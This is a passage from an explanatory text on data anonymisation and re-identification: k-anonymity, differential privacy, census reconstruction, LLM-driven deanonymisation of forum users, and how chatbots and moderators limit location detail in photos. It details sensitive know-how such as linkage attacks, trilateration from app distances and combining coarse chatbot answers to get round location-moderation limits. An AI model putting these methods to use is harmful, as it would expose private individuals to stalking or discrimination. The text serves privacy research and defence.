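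Researchers often need individual records instead of tables of counts, to study combinations that nobody has tabulated. Removing the names from those records isn't enough to protect people's identities. *k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) describes how a Massachusetts agency shared the medical records of about 135,000 state employees and their families without names, but with postcode, birth date and sex. The Cambridge voter list, which Sweeney bought for twenty dollars, included the same three details alongside names. William Weld, then the state's governor, lived in Cambridge. Six voters had his birth date, three of them were men, and only one lived in his postcode, so Sweeney could tell which medical records were his.

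Postcode, birth date and sex are *quasi-identifiers*, facts that don't name a person but help to single them out when combined. *Protecting Privacy when Disclosing Information* (Samarati and Sweeney, 1998) proposed that every combination of quasi-identifier values in a released table should appear in at least k records. A table with this property is *k-anonymous*. To produce one, the publisher makes the quasi-identifiers less precise, for example by dropping the last digit of the postcode, and removes records that still stand out.

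Suppose a hospital wants to release six records with k = 3. The second and third columns below show what it knows, and the last three show what it publishes.

| Record | Age | Postcode | Published age | Published postcode | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 4301 | 30–39 | 430* | Diabetes |
| 2 | 34 | 4304 | 30–39 | 430* | Diabetes |
| 3 | 38 | 4307 | 30–39 | 430* | Diabetes |
| 4 | 45 | 4211 | 40–59 | 421* | Asthma |
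| 5 | 52 | 4216 | 40–59 | 421* | Depression |
| 6 | 57 | 4218 | 40–59 | 421* | Diabetes |

Each patient had a unique combination of age and postcode, but each published combination matches three records. If a colleague knows that a woman is 34, lives in postcode 4304 and went to this hospital, they have only a one-in-three chance of picking her record. But they still learn that she has diabetes, because all three matching patients have it.

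In *ℓ-Diversity*, Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues describe a homogeneity attack, which reveals a person's diagnosis when everyone in their group shares it. They imagine 60,000 records with three possible diagnoses that are unrelated to the quasi-identifiers. If the publisher divides the records into groups of five, about one group in 81 will share a single diagnosis by chance, which exposes about 740 people. In real data, diagnoses do depend on age and place, so the proportion may be higher. The table that Sweeney used to illustrate k-anonymity has the same flaw, because two of its five groups each contain only one medical problem.

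Background knowledge can have a similar effect. In one of Machanavajjhala and colleagues' examples, a Japanese patient belongs to a group in which everyone has either heart disease or a viral infection. An acquaintance who knows that heart disease is rare among Japanese people can guess that the patient has the infection.

### l-diversity and t-closeness

Machanavajjhala and colleagues' remedy is *l-diversity*, which requires every group to contain at least l "well-represented" values of the sensitive attribute. In the simplest version, this means l different values. The first group in the hospital's table has only one diagnosis, so it fails for l = 2, while the second has three and passes for l = 3. Stricter versions also limit how much the most common value dominates. To work out a patient's diagnosis by elimination, someone then has to rule out l − 1 alternatives.

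*t-Closeness* (Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian, 2007) showed that diverse groups can still reveal a lot. Suppose 1% of the people in a table have tested positive for a virus. A group with equal numbers of positive and negative results is as diverse as possible, but anyone in it now appears to have a 50% chance of being infected. A group with 49 positive results and one negative also counts as being as diverse as a group with one positive and 49 negative. Diversity also depends on how finely the values are divided. A group whose members have a gastric ulcer, gastritis or stomach cancer has three diagnoses, but everyone in it has a stomach problem. That would be enough for the employer in the previous section, who wants to avoid hiring sick people.

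Li and colleagues instead proposed *t-closeness*, which requires the distribution of sensitive values in every group to be within a distance t of the distribution in the whole table. This distance depends on how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other, so a group with only low salaries is further from the whole table than a group with mixed salaries. For the virus test, the distance is the difference between the group's infection rate and the whole table's. With t = 0.1, a group's infection rate can be at most 11%, which rules out the 50% group.

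Li and colleagues acknowledge that this measure treats a change from 1% to 11% the same as a change from 40% to 50%, although the first multiplies a person's apparent risk by eleven and the second by only 1.25. t-closeness also doesn't protect anyone from what the table as a whole reveals. If the records come from an HIV clinic, everyone known to be in the table is exposed even if every group matches the whole table. The rule also removes some of the patterns medical researchers look for, because it limits how far diagnoses can vary with age or place.

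These methods also depend on the publisher's choice of quasi-identifiers. Harvard and MIT released a file on 476,532 students of their online courses after experts had made it 5-anonymous to comply with American student privacy law. Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, looked for matches on LinkedIn for 135 of the students and identified three, each of whom had failed to complete at least one course. Cohen estimates that thousands more could be vulnerable.

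### Uniqueness in location data

Quasi-identifiers are hardest to choose when someone's record contains hundreds of facts that other people might know. A phone's location history is one such record, because a friend, a colleague or an online photo could reveal any point in it. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013) studied fifteen months of phone records for 1.5 million people, in which each point gave the hour and the nearest antenna. It found that four points chosen at random from a person's history were enough to single out 95% of people.

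They then made the data coarser by merging neighbouring antennas and lengthening the time intervals. The proportion of people who were unique fell roughly as the tenth root of the resolution. If that relationship held exactly, making the data ten times coarser would reduce the proportion by only about a fifth, and halving it would require data about a thousand times coarser.

This happens because few people fit all four points, even if many fit each one. Suppose one person in 100 fits each point and the points are independent. Then only one person in 100 million would fit all four. If the publisher doubles the size of the areas, so that one person in 50 fits each point, only about one in six million would fit all four, and the data covers just 1.5 million people. Real movements aren't independent, since people who live in the same suburb often commute to the same centre, but they vary enough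 to produce the same effect.

Having more people in the data doesn't help much either. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* reports on three months of records for a million people. With three known points, 98% of people were unique in a sample of 100,000, and 93% were still unique in the full million. With two points, 69% were unique. Results vary from place to place. In phone data from Shenzhen, according to *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*, four points singled out nearly 75% of people, and adding more points raised this to nearly 80% at most.

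To identify a person who is unique in a dataset, an attacker still needs the data and has to know a few of the person's whereabouts. A chatbot that names the city in a single photo reveals only one very coarse data point. But if an assistant handles someone's photos for a year and names only the city and date for each one, the list might still fit nobody else.

### Downcoding

Publishers want to keep detail, so they have a reason to coarsen data only as much as k-anonymity requires. Cohen showed that coarsening this little can let a reader restore some of the detail. He calls the attack *downcoding* because it moves values from broad categories back down to specific ones.

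In his simplest example, a table records whether each of four people is old and whether they are rich, and k is 2. Two people are neither old nor rich, so their records already match. The other two are old, but only one of them is rich, so the publisher hides the wealth of both. Someone who knows that the publisher never hides more than necessary can infer that exactly one of them is rich, because if both or neither were, their records would already have matched. Since their records are otherwise identical, the reader has recovered the whole table, apart from the order of the rows.

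Cohen proved two theorems about this for tables with enough columns. The first shows that for some fairly natural, clustered data, an attacker can almost always narrow down at least three-eighths of the attributes in a fixed fraction of the records. The second shows that for some more contrived data, the attacker can recover every attribute of every record with a probability as close to certainty as desired. The attacks work against any method that uses a fixed hierarchy, such as city, country and continent, and never coarsens more than necessary. Treating every column as a quasi-identifier doesn't prevent them, and neither does l-diversity or t-closeness.

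It's less clear how much this threatens real releases. The theorems show that some kinds of data are vulnerable, but not that most data is, and the attacker has to know roughly how the data is distributed. Cohen hadn't tested the attack on anonymisation software and knew of no package that is guaranteed to coarsen data as little as possible.

A chatbot could easily have the same weakness, though, because "give the most specific answer that is still safe" is a natural rule for one. Suppose it names the smallest area with at least 1,000 households, and a rural municipality has 4,000 households in its one town and 600 in scattered hamlets. Given a photo of a house in the town, the chatbot names the town. If it names only the municipality, the house must be in a hamlet, so an answer that seems to cover 4,600 households covers only 600. The chatbot could avoid this by always stopping at the municipality,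 but its answers about the town would then be vaguer than necessary. Keeping the rule secret wouldn't help for long, since anyone can upload photos from known places and see what it answers.

### Estimating how many people fit an answer

An agency can check its tables against these rules because it has the records. Samarati and Sweeney recognised that protection depends on how many people in the world fit a record, but they thought a data holder could not count them, so they counted matching records in the released table instead. If a table has one record per person and three records match, at least three people in the world match too. A chatbot that answers a question about a photo or a forum post has no such table, so it has to estimate how many people in the world match.

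Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, developed a method for doing this called BRANCH. A language model orders the personal facts in a text to suit the available statistics and identifies which facts depend on which others. It then estimates each proportion separately and multiplies them all by the population size. Suppose a woman writes that she is a nurse on maternity leave in a city of 400,000 people. If 1% of residents are nurses and 3% of nurses are on maternity leave, about 120 people fit. A model that ignored the dependence would use the proportion of all residents on maternity leave, which is lower because residents include men and pensioners. If that proportion were 0.5%, the model would get 20 people instead of 120.

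Zheng and colleagues tested BRANCH on Reddit posts and chatbot conversations, for which annotators had worked out reference figures from published statistics. About 73% of its estimates were within a factor of five of the reference, which is accurate enough to tell a dozen people from a million but not to enforce a precise threshold. To be reasonably sure that at least 10 people fit an answer, a chatbot would need an estimate of at least 50, and even that could be too low a bar, since about a quarter of the estimates were off by more than a factor of five in one direction or the other. The test was also easier than real use because the researchers gave the models a list of the personal facts in each text, which a chatbot would have to find by itself. But the models they used, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, are now old, and newer ones may do better. Estimates that varied a lot when the model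 repeated them were also less accurate, so a chatbot could give vaguer answers when its own estimates disagree.

BRANCH needs only a text and produces a single number, so other software can use it as a component. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) applies it to prompts to limit what they reveal about the users who wrote them.

The estimate is much easier for a location. Census offices publish the number of households in each area, so a chatbot that has narrowed a photo down to a neighbourhood could look up how many households are there. It could also adopt a fixed minimum population, like the 50,000 people in the British survey guidance.

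The number of people who fit a description is the right thing to estimate only when the secret is someone's identity, as with the anonymous nurse. A user who asks about a named colleague's health already knows who the person is, so sharing an age and job with thousands of others doesn't protect the colleague. The protection depends instead on how many diagnoses remain plausible after the answer and how likely each one is, which is closer to what l-diversity and t-closeness measure. To estimate that, the chatbot would need to know how common each condition is among similar people and what the user has already noticed about the colleague.

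The relevant population also depends on what the reader already knows. The nurse's own manager knows which ward she works on, so the relevant population is that ward's staff, and she may be the only one of them on maternity leave. Similarly, the manager in the previous section could tell which employee was having hospital treatment.

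## Can coarse answers be combined, and what does differential privacy guarantee?

Suppose a chatbot never states anything about a person that fits fewer than 1,000 people. A user asks it about an anonymous blogger in a city of one million. It says that she is in an age band that covers one resident in 16, which leaves 62,500 people, and that she is a woman, which leaves about 31,250. It then names her occupation, which 1 in 500 residents share, and mentions that she rides a motorcycle, which is true of 1 in 60. About one person is left:

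```
1,000,000 × 1/16 × 1/2 × 1/500 × 1/60 ≈ 1.04
```

Every answer passed the chatbot's test, because even the rarest fact, the occupation, fits 2,000 residents on its own.

The calculation assumes that the facts are independent, meaning that women are as likely as men to have the occupation, and people in the occupation are as likely as anyone else to ride a motorcycle. Real facts are often related, as with the nurse on maternity leave. If 90% of the people in the occupation are women, about two people fit instead of one.

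An expected number of one match also doesn't guarantee that the blogger is the only match. She certainly fits, and on average about one other resident will too. If such matches occur at random, there is a 35% chance that nobody else fits, and a user who picks one of the matches at random will be right about 62% of the time. Adding a fact that is true of 1 in 10 people raises the chance that she is the only match to 90%.

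### Differencing

Figures about groups can be combined in the same way. Suppose a company's assistant gives average salaries only for groups of at least ten people. A user asks about a team of 12 and gets €41,000, then asks about the members who have been there for more than a year, which excludes only one newcomer, and gets €40,000. Both groups meet the ten-person minimum and neither question names the newcomer, but the two answers together reveal the newcomer's salary. The team earns 12 × 41,000 = €492,000 and the other eleven earn 11 × 40,000 = €440,000, so the newcomer earns €52,000. Statisticians call this *differencing*.

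Overlapping tables have the same weakness. Suppose an agency publishes the number of benefit claimants in a district of 1,040 households, and also in a school catchment area that covers all but three of them. Anyone can subtract the second number from the first to get the number of claimants in those three households. To prevent this, the agency has to check every new table against all the earlier ones, including those with different boundaries.

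Rounding helps at first. If the assistant had rounded its averages to the nearest €1,000, the newcomer's salary could have been anywhere between €40,500 and €63,500. But the user can ask about other groups that include the newcomer, and each answer may narrow the range. In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that if a system answers enough questions about totals, with errors much smaller than the square root of the number of people, someone can reconstruct almost the whole database. For 10,000 people who each answered yes or no, the errors would have to be around 100 to prevent this.

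### Distances in dating apps

Some dating apps used to show how far away another user was, rounded to the nearest kilometre or mile. A single reading of "3 km away" placed that user somewhere in a ring around the viewer covering about 19 square kilometres. But a viewer who took readings from several places could narrow this to the much smaller area where the rings overlapped. The viewer could also find an exact distance by moving until the display changed from 3 km to 4 km, at which point the other person was exactly 3.5 km away. Three exact distances from known places are enough to fix a position on a map.

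The app would protect people better by moving each person's position to the centre of a large grid square before calculating any distance. Someone who collected hundreds of distances would then find only the centre of the square. Rounding distances to the nearest 5 km wouldn't have solved the problem, because the displayed number would still change at an exact distance from the person.

A chatbot could follow the same principle by choosing one broad area for a photo and basing every later answer on that area. Otherwise, a model that refuses to name the street may still reveal whether the house is north of the river or uphill from the station. Twenty yes-or-no answers that each halve the possibilities can identify one home among a million. Researchers have questioned models about photos step by step, as the next section describes.

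### Reconstructing the 2010 US census

The largest demonstration of combining figures used the 2010 US census. The Census Bureau had published more than 150 billion statistics, many of them for census blocks, the smallest areas it uses. Some blocks have only one resident. The Bureau was much more careful with individual records, releasing only a 10% sample and naming no area with fewer than 100,000 people. Besides aggregation, the main protection for the block tables was *swapping*, in which the Bureau exchanged the locations of some households before compiling the tables.

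In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) tried to reconstruct individual records from 34 of the 180 sets of tables. Abowd had been the Bureau's chief scientist, and many of his co-authors also worked there. For a South Dakota block with one resident, they only had to read the tables. One table shows that the resident is white, another that he is a man aged 25 to 29, and another that he is not Hispanic. For larger blocks, they treated each published count as an equation and used software to find a set of records that satisfied all the equations.

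They also calculated how much any other solution could differ from the one they had found. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, no other solution was possible if ages were grouped into 38 bands. An outsider could confirm this without seeing any confidential data. Nationwide, 91.9% of the reconstructed records matched a real response on block, sex, age band, race and ethnicity, but only 46.6% matched when exact age was used instead of age band.

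The reconstructed records had no names, so the researchers linked them by block, sex and age to lists that included names. This gave each named person a race and ethnicity, which they compared with that person's real census response. They did this once with commercial databases from around 2010 and once, to simulate a very well-informed attacker, with accurate names, addresses and ages from the census itself.

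| Source of names | People linked to a record | Race and ethnicity correct | Share of links that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial databases | 166.1 million (57.9%) | 68.5 million (23.9%) | 41.2% |
| The census itself | 267.8 million (97.0%) | 208.5 million (75.5%) | 77.9% |

Critics of earlier versions of this work had already argued that such figures prove little. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, asked how many matches would occur by chance. They filled 10,000 simulated blocks with random people and found that a random combination of age and sex matched someone on a block 52.6% of the time. Guessing that everyone on a block has its most common race and ethnicity would be right for 77.8% of people. Together these give a match rate of about 41%, not far below the 46.5% the Bureau had then reported. They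 added that an intruder couldn't tell which matches were right, and that most census facts are not very sensitive.

Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and each would attach different records to different people. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* pointed out that anyone can guess that a person belongs to the majority group on their block. The census is meant to allow such guesses, so it is odd to count them as an attack.

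Abowd and colleagues' results partly support the critics. With the commercial databases, guessing that everyone had the most common race and ethnicity on their block was right for 45.9% of the links, a higher share than with the reconstruction. But this method almost always fails for people who differ from their neighbours, so the researchers looked at those people separately. They found 3.4 million people who weren't in their block's largest racial and ethnic group, were the only person of their sex and age band there, and lived in a block with only one possible reconstruction. With accurate names, the attack produced an inference for 2.4 million of them and was right 95.2% of the time. Guessing the majority group was right 2.5% of the time, and guessing at random in proportion to the block's population was right 20.2% of the time.

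This also answers Muralidhar's objection for the 97 million people whose blocks have only one solution. Abowd and colleagues say the simulation overstated the role of chance because it let several random people match the same real person, whereas their own matching used each record only once.

The reply shows that the tables exposed people, but it supports a figure of about 2.3 million much better than the 68 million or 208 million in the table above. The harm to those people is less clear, because the attacker must already know their name, address, sex and age, and learns only their race and ethnicity, which their neighbours probably know. Other census tables cover more sensitive matters, such as same-sex marriages and adopted children, but the researchers didn't try to reconstruct those tables. *Anonymization*, a review of the field, identified no other successful attack of this kind on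 real published statistics.

### Linking pseudonymous accounts

The census attack relied on tables with matching columns, but language models can combine facts scattered through ordinary writing. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) began with 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts and removed names, usernames and links, but kept interests, demographic details and institutions, which they judged too broad to identify anyone alone. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

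People who link to their LinkedIn profiles are making little effort to stay anonymous, so the researchers also tested the agent on interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published after redacting some details. The agent named 11 of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The researchers judged nine of these identifications to be correct, although they couldn't fully verify them.

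In larger tests, a fixed series of steps replaced the agent. A model summarises each account, and software converts the summaries into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that are close together when the summaries have similar meanings. The software then picks the 100 candidates closest to the target. Other models choose the best match and output a confidence level, so the attacker can ignore doubtful matches.

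The researchers used this method to look for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of its matches were right, the method found 45.1% of the owners' accounts. An older technique, adapted from one that had linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, found 0.1%. With 90% of matches right, the share the new method found fell gradually as candidates were added, from 68.3% among 1,000 to 55.2% among 89,000.

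Their test on film discussions is the clearest evidence that people become easier to identify as coarse facts about them accumulate. They took 9,781 Reddit users who had posted in a large film forum and at least one smaller one, and treated the two sets of posts as if they came from different accounts. They reduced each set to film titles, dates and reviews. With 90% of its matches correct, the method linked only 3.1% of the users who had mentioned one film in both places, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

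Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these success rates are probably higher than they would be for people who take care to stay anonymous. But the tests used models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. Ruggles and Van Riper's point that an intruder can't tell which matches are right is also weaker here, because the attacker can use the models' stated confidence to decide which matches to trust.

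### Differential privacy

It is hard to check every combination of answers in advance, since nobody knows what else people will publish. *Differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, avoids the problem by limiting how much any one person's data can affect the results. A method M that uses some randomness is differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible results:

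```
Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]
```

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, changing one person's record can make a result at most 1.105 times as likely, and at ε = 1, at most 2.72 times. Differential privacy is a property of the process that produces the results, unlike k-anonymity, which is a property of a finished table. The guarantee holds whatever the reader already knows.

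The standard way to publish a count is the *Laplace mechanism*, which adds a random number z with this probability density:

```
p(z) = (ε / 2Δ) · e^(−ε|z| / Δ)
```

Here Δ is the most that one person's record can change the result, which is 1 for a count. Suppose a database contains 40 people with diabetes if a certain woman has it, and 39 if she doesn't. Any published figure is at most one unit closer to one of these counts than to the other, so it is at most e^ε times as likely under one as under the other, as the definition requires. At ε = 1, the noise is between −3 and 3 about 95% of the time. At ε = 0.1, that range widens to between −30 and 30, which hardly matters for a count of 40,000 but makes a count of 40 useless.

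Suppose a survey asks people whether they have ever used illegal drugs. Someone who knows everyone else's answer thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a particular man said yes. A differentially private result can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. At ε = 1 they can rise to 2.72 to 9, or about 23%, and at ε = 0.1 to 1.105 to 9, or about 11%.

The calculation assumes that this person knows all the other answers, so that the man's own answer is the only thing left to learn. Someone who knows less could change their mind about the man by more, because they also learn from the result about the other people in the survey, whom he may resemble.

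### Repeated questions

When a system publishes several results with separate noise, their ε values add up. This rule, called *composition*, lets us calculate how much protection remains after any number of results. For example, ten answers at ε = 1 give a total of ε = 10. Someone's odds on a guess about the man in the survey could then grow by a factor of about 22,000, which would raise a 10% belief above 99.9%.

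That is the worst case, and the Laplace mechanism usually reveals less. Suppose someone who knows all the other answers thinks the man is equally likely to have said yes or no. They can guess his answer by checking whether the published count is closer to the total with his yes or without it. At ε = 1 per release, this guess is right about 70% of the time after one release, and about 87% of the time if they average ten releases of the same count. Ten releases therefore give him much weaker protection than one, but still some.

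An organisation can instead fix a total ε in advance, called a *privacy budget*, and divide it among the questions it expects. With a budget of ε = 1 and ten questions, each answer gets ε = 0.1 and therefore ten times as much noise as a single answer using the whole budget. Once the organisation has used up the budget, it has to stop answering or accept weaker protection.

k-anonymity has no such rule. Suppose a man's colleague knows that he has been a patient at two hospitals, and that each has published a 3-anonymous table. At the first, the three patients who match him have diabetes, asthma and depression. At the second, they have diabetes, migraine and gout. If both hospitals recorded the same illness, he has diabetes, even though each table on its own left three possibilities.

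### Noise or coarsening in US statistics

The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. Abowd and colleagues applied the new system to the 2010 data and repeated the attack with accurate names. The attack's accuracy for the most exposed people fell from about 95% to 22%, close to what proportional guessing achieves. Swapping half of all households reduced it only to 78%.

Many people who use the data disliked the noise. In *When Privacy Protection Goes Wrong*, Ruggles (2024) complains that the Bureau deliberately added error to every population figure for areas smaller than a state. Noise can badly distort figures for small populations. Full Stack Economics' *Why the 2020 census has 9 fake people in a single house* describes a house where the census reported 14 residents, although at most five lived there.

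On 4 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce restricted the methods the Bureau may use. NPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that the order bans noise and makes coarsening the preferred form of protection, a change the department said would maintain public confidence in the data. Abowd told NPR that plans for the 2030 data used to draw voting districts would have to be completely redesigned and that the level of detail would fall drastically. APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026), written on behalf of public data users, expects less privacy, less usable data or both, and says the order has already delayed the American Community Survey indefinitely.

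Coarsening can protect people in the census, but it probably has to be severe. The 2010 tables already used age bands and totals, and people were still exposed because there were so many tables for such small areas. Without adding noise, the Bureau has to publish fewer tables or make the areas larger, and it has no equivalent of differential privacy's composition rule for judging when it has done enough.

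### What the guarantee leaves out

Dwork and Moni Naor proved that no useful published result can be guaranteed to reveal nothing new about a person, because there is always some background knowledge that turns it into a disclosure. Suppose someone knows that a woman is five centimetres shorter than the average woman in her country. Once a statistics office publishes the average, they can work out her height, whether or not the office measured her.

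Differential privacy therefore promises only that including a person's data lets others learn almost nothing extra about them. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, give the example of Mr. S, a 40-year-old smoker. Medical studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who knows that he smokes can conclude that his risk is higher. The studies didn't include him, since they took place before he was born. Bun and colleagues argue that to call this conclusion a violation of his privacy would be "to define science to be a privacy attack".

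*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) makes a similar point about how to measure privacy loss. If we compare what someone believes before and after a release, any general knowledge they gain from it counts as a violation. The paper instead uses a leave-one-out approach, which compares what people could infer from the release with what they could have inferred if the person's record had been missing.

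Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala argued in 2011 that removing a person's record may not remove the evidence about them. Suppose Bob lives in a household of ten, and a contagious disease infects either all of them or none. The count of cases will be ten higher if Bob is ill than if he is not. At ε = 1 the Laplace mechanism usually adds noise of less than 3, so the published count could easily reveal whether Bob is ill. Differential privacy allows this because deleting only Bob's record would leave the other nine cases in the data.

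Defenders can reply that people still learn about Bob's illness from other people's records, and that differential privacy could protect his household as a group. For a group of ten, this requires an ε one-tenth as large and ten times as much noise. But the organisation has to know which records belong together, and it can't do this for every family, workplace and circle of friends at once. Kifer later co-wrote a defence of the Bureau's methods with Abowd and others, so someone can accept this criticism and still think differential privacy is the best choice for a census.

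Han and Wang's *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees* examines how much people can learn about an individual from other people's records when the published answers are differentially private. They can learn a lot. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 people who do a certain job in one town have lung damage. Even at ε = 0.1, the noise is small compared with these counts, so anyone can conclude that a person with that job in that town has about a 95% chance of lung damage. A study that hid this rate would be useless to the workers' doctors, but publishing it also lets their insurers see it.

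The two sides are answering different questions. Differential privacy gives a good answer to someone deciding whether to join a study, who wants to know whether their data will be used against them. Mr. S may want to know whether his insurer should be allowed to charge him more, and it makes no difference to him that the evidence came from other people. Wachter and Mittelstadt's right to reasonable inferences addresses that question, but differential privacy doesn't.

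### A single photo

The woman outside her home in Porto is in the same position as Mr. S. A company could train its model with differential privacy, so that no single person's data has much effect on it. This would help against memorisation, but the model could still recognise Porto from tiles and street signs that appear in many other pictures. Her own photo reaches the model only when the stranger uploads it. The guarantee covers the training data and does not limit what the model may infer from a new photo.

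The definition could apply to the photo itself, by treating it as a database with one record. The answer would then have to be almost as likely for any other photo. The chatbot in an earlier section that answered a yes-or-no question about pregnancy correctly 75% of the time meets this standard with ε ≈ 1.1. It is three times as likely to say yes about someone who is pregnant as about someone who isn't. With more possible answers, accuracy is much lower. If the chatbot has to choose among 1,000 cities with ε = 1, it can name the right one at most about 0.3% of the time. To be right half the time, it would need ε ≈ 6.9, and at that level an answer could raise a stranger's suspicion from 10% to 99%.

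A weaker version, called geo-indistinguishability, requires similar answers only for nearby places. For two places d kilometres apart, no answer can be more than e^(εd) times as likely for one as for the other. At ε = 1 per kilometre, the chatbot's answer could easily distinguish Porto from Lisbon but not one street from the next. This method coarsens answers with random noise, and composition applies here too. If someone uploads ten photos of the same house and the chatbot adds new noise to each answer, averaging the answers will give a much better estimate of the house's location.

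Lermen and colleagues likewise note that k-anonymity and differential privacy were designed for structured databases and don't account for attacks like theirs. The forum posts in their tests were already public in full, so there was no published statistic to add noise to.

### Consistent answers, memory and query limits

The most useful idea for a chatbot in this work is that protection depends on all the answers about a person together. The simplest way to apply it is to give consistent answers, as the Australian Bureau of Statistics does. If the stranger keeps asking about the photo in the hope that the model slips, he should then get the same area each time. But the software may treat a cropped copy or a second photo of the house as a new case. Consistency also doesn't prevent differencing, which revealed the newcomer's salary even though the assistant's averages were consistent.

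The chatbot could also remember what it has already said about someone and check how many people fit all of it. With a threshold of 1,000 people, it could have given the blogger's age band and sex, which left 31,250 people, but not her occupation, which would have left about 62. It would have to recognise that several questions concern the same person and estimate how the facts are related, which Zheng and colleagues showed is difficult even for one text.

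Refusals can also reveal the answer. Suppose a user asks whether the blogger is one of the city's 40 midwives. If the chatbot says no when the answer is no, and refuses when the answer is yes because 40 people is too small a group, then a refusal means yes. To prevent this, it has to refuse whenever a yes would reveal too much, whoever the question is about and whatever the true answer is. Using memory to protect the woman also reduces privacy, because the company has to keep a file on her and on who has been asking about her.

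Limiting the number of questions avoids some of these difficulties, but the limit would have to be very low. Four answers were enough to single out the blogger, and people often ask a chatbot more than four questions in innocent conversations. Limits are more promising against someone who wants to process thousands of accounts. Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites restrict how quickly anyone can download user data. They are pessimistic about AI companies detecting such attacks, because each step looks like an ordinary request to summarise, search or compare texts.

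All these measures work best against someone who uses one account with one company. A stranger could ask one chatbot for the woman's age and another for her neighbourhood, and neither company would know about the other answer. Composition still applies to the two answers together, but nobody tracks the total privacy loss. The companies could share their records, but that would create a joint database of private individuals and the people looking for them.

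Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to limit. A user who runs one can erase its memory before each question and ask as many questions as they like. They can also remove any instruction to answer coarsely, or have the model rank every candidate street, and then they don't need to combine coarse answers.

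## Do AI models choose the right level of detail?

To limit detail, a chatbot has to pick a level that suits the photo, such as the city for the woman outside her home, and then write an answer that keeps to it. Researchers have tested this mostly with photo locations, which have familiar levels and a true answer to check against. Models from 2024 were already fairly good at spotting when a reply went past a level someone else had set, but choosing the level has proved much harder. In the main test, the best model matched the human judges' choice on about half of the photos, while never giving a location would have matched it on 40%.

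### Enforcing a level that someone else has set

Mendes, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models*, studied the easier task of enforcing a limit that someone else has set. An administrator, such as a social network, decides how much location detail a chatbot may reveal. A second model, the moderator, reads each reply before the user sees it and blocks any that reveals more.

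The researchers bought 1,000 stock photos that resembled ordinary social media pictures. Their staff questioned GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, about where each photo was taken. After each of its 4,072 replies, they recorded whether the conversation had revealed the country, city, neighbourhood, name of the place or coordinates. GPT-4V first placed a photo of a food truck in the United States, because the signs were in English and the prices in dollars. When asked about the menu, it pointed out that the phone number had a New Orleans area code. If the administrator allows only the country to be revealed, the moderator should let the first reply through and block the second.

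The researchers scored moderators using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a moderator misses a reply it should block or blocks a harmless one. The best moderators scored about 0.8 when protecting the country, city or neighbourhood. Names of restaurants and buildings were harder to protect. GPT-4V, which had only written instructions, did 10% to 15% worse on these names than smaller models trained on example conversations. One likely reason is that a reply can mention a business without implying that the photo shows it. For coordinates, a simple search for number patterns scored 0.78, slightly better than GPT-4V's 0.76.

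A moderator that does well on single replies can still fail over a whole conversation, because one missed reply is enough to reveal the location. Mendes and colleagues set the moderators to let replies reveal only the country, then entered whatever got through into a mapping service. With GPT-4V, the best moderator in this test, the service still placed 3% of the photos within 20 km of their true location. The researchers doubt that a social network worried about automated attacks could accept that rate, which would expose 30,000 of every million photos.

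Newer models would probably make better moderators, but the administrator would still have to choose a single level of detail for all photos, whether they show a landmark or a child's bedroom.

### Choosing a level from the photo

Several of the same researchers then worked with Yang and colleagues on VLM-GeoPrivacy, a test in which the model has to judge the right level of detail from the photo itself, as contextual integrity would require. The test contains 1,200 real photos, nearly all from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The researchers picked photos that showed something sensitive, such as a face, a protest or a licence plate.

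Human annotators decided whether a model should withhold each photo's location, give the country or city, or give the exact place. They first answered six questions about the photo, including how recognisable the place was, whether the photographer had meant to capture it and whether a face was visible. Under written rules, they had to withhold the location of homes, children, religious gatherings, political events and illegal acts, with some exceptions for public places. They could choose the exact place when a landmark or view was clearly the subject. When two annotators labelled the same 200 photos, their agreement on the level of detail was 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

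This agreement shows that trained people can apply the rules consistently, but not that the public would choose the same levels. The researchers wrote the rules themselves, partly from privacy law. The labels also don't depend on who is asking, so under them the stalker and the journalist should get the same answer. Yang and colleagues defend this by arguing that a model usually has only the photo to go on and that the person asking may be malicious.

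The researchers then asked 14 models where each photo was taken and told them to choose an appropriate level of detail to disclose. People don't normally include this instruction, so the results may make the models look better than they would in ordinary use. Another model classified how specific each answer was, and its classifications matched human checks about 96% of the time.

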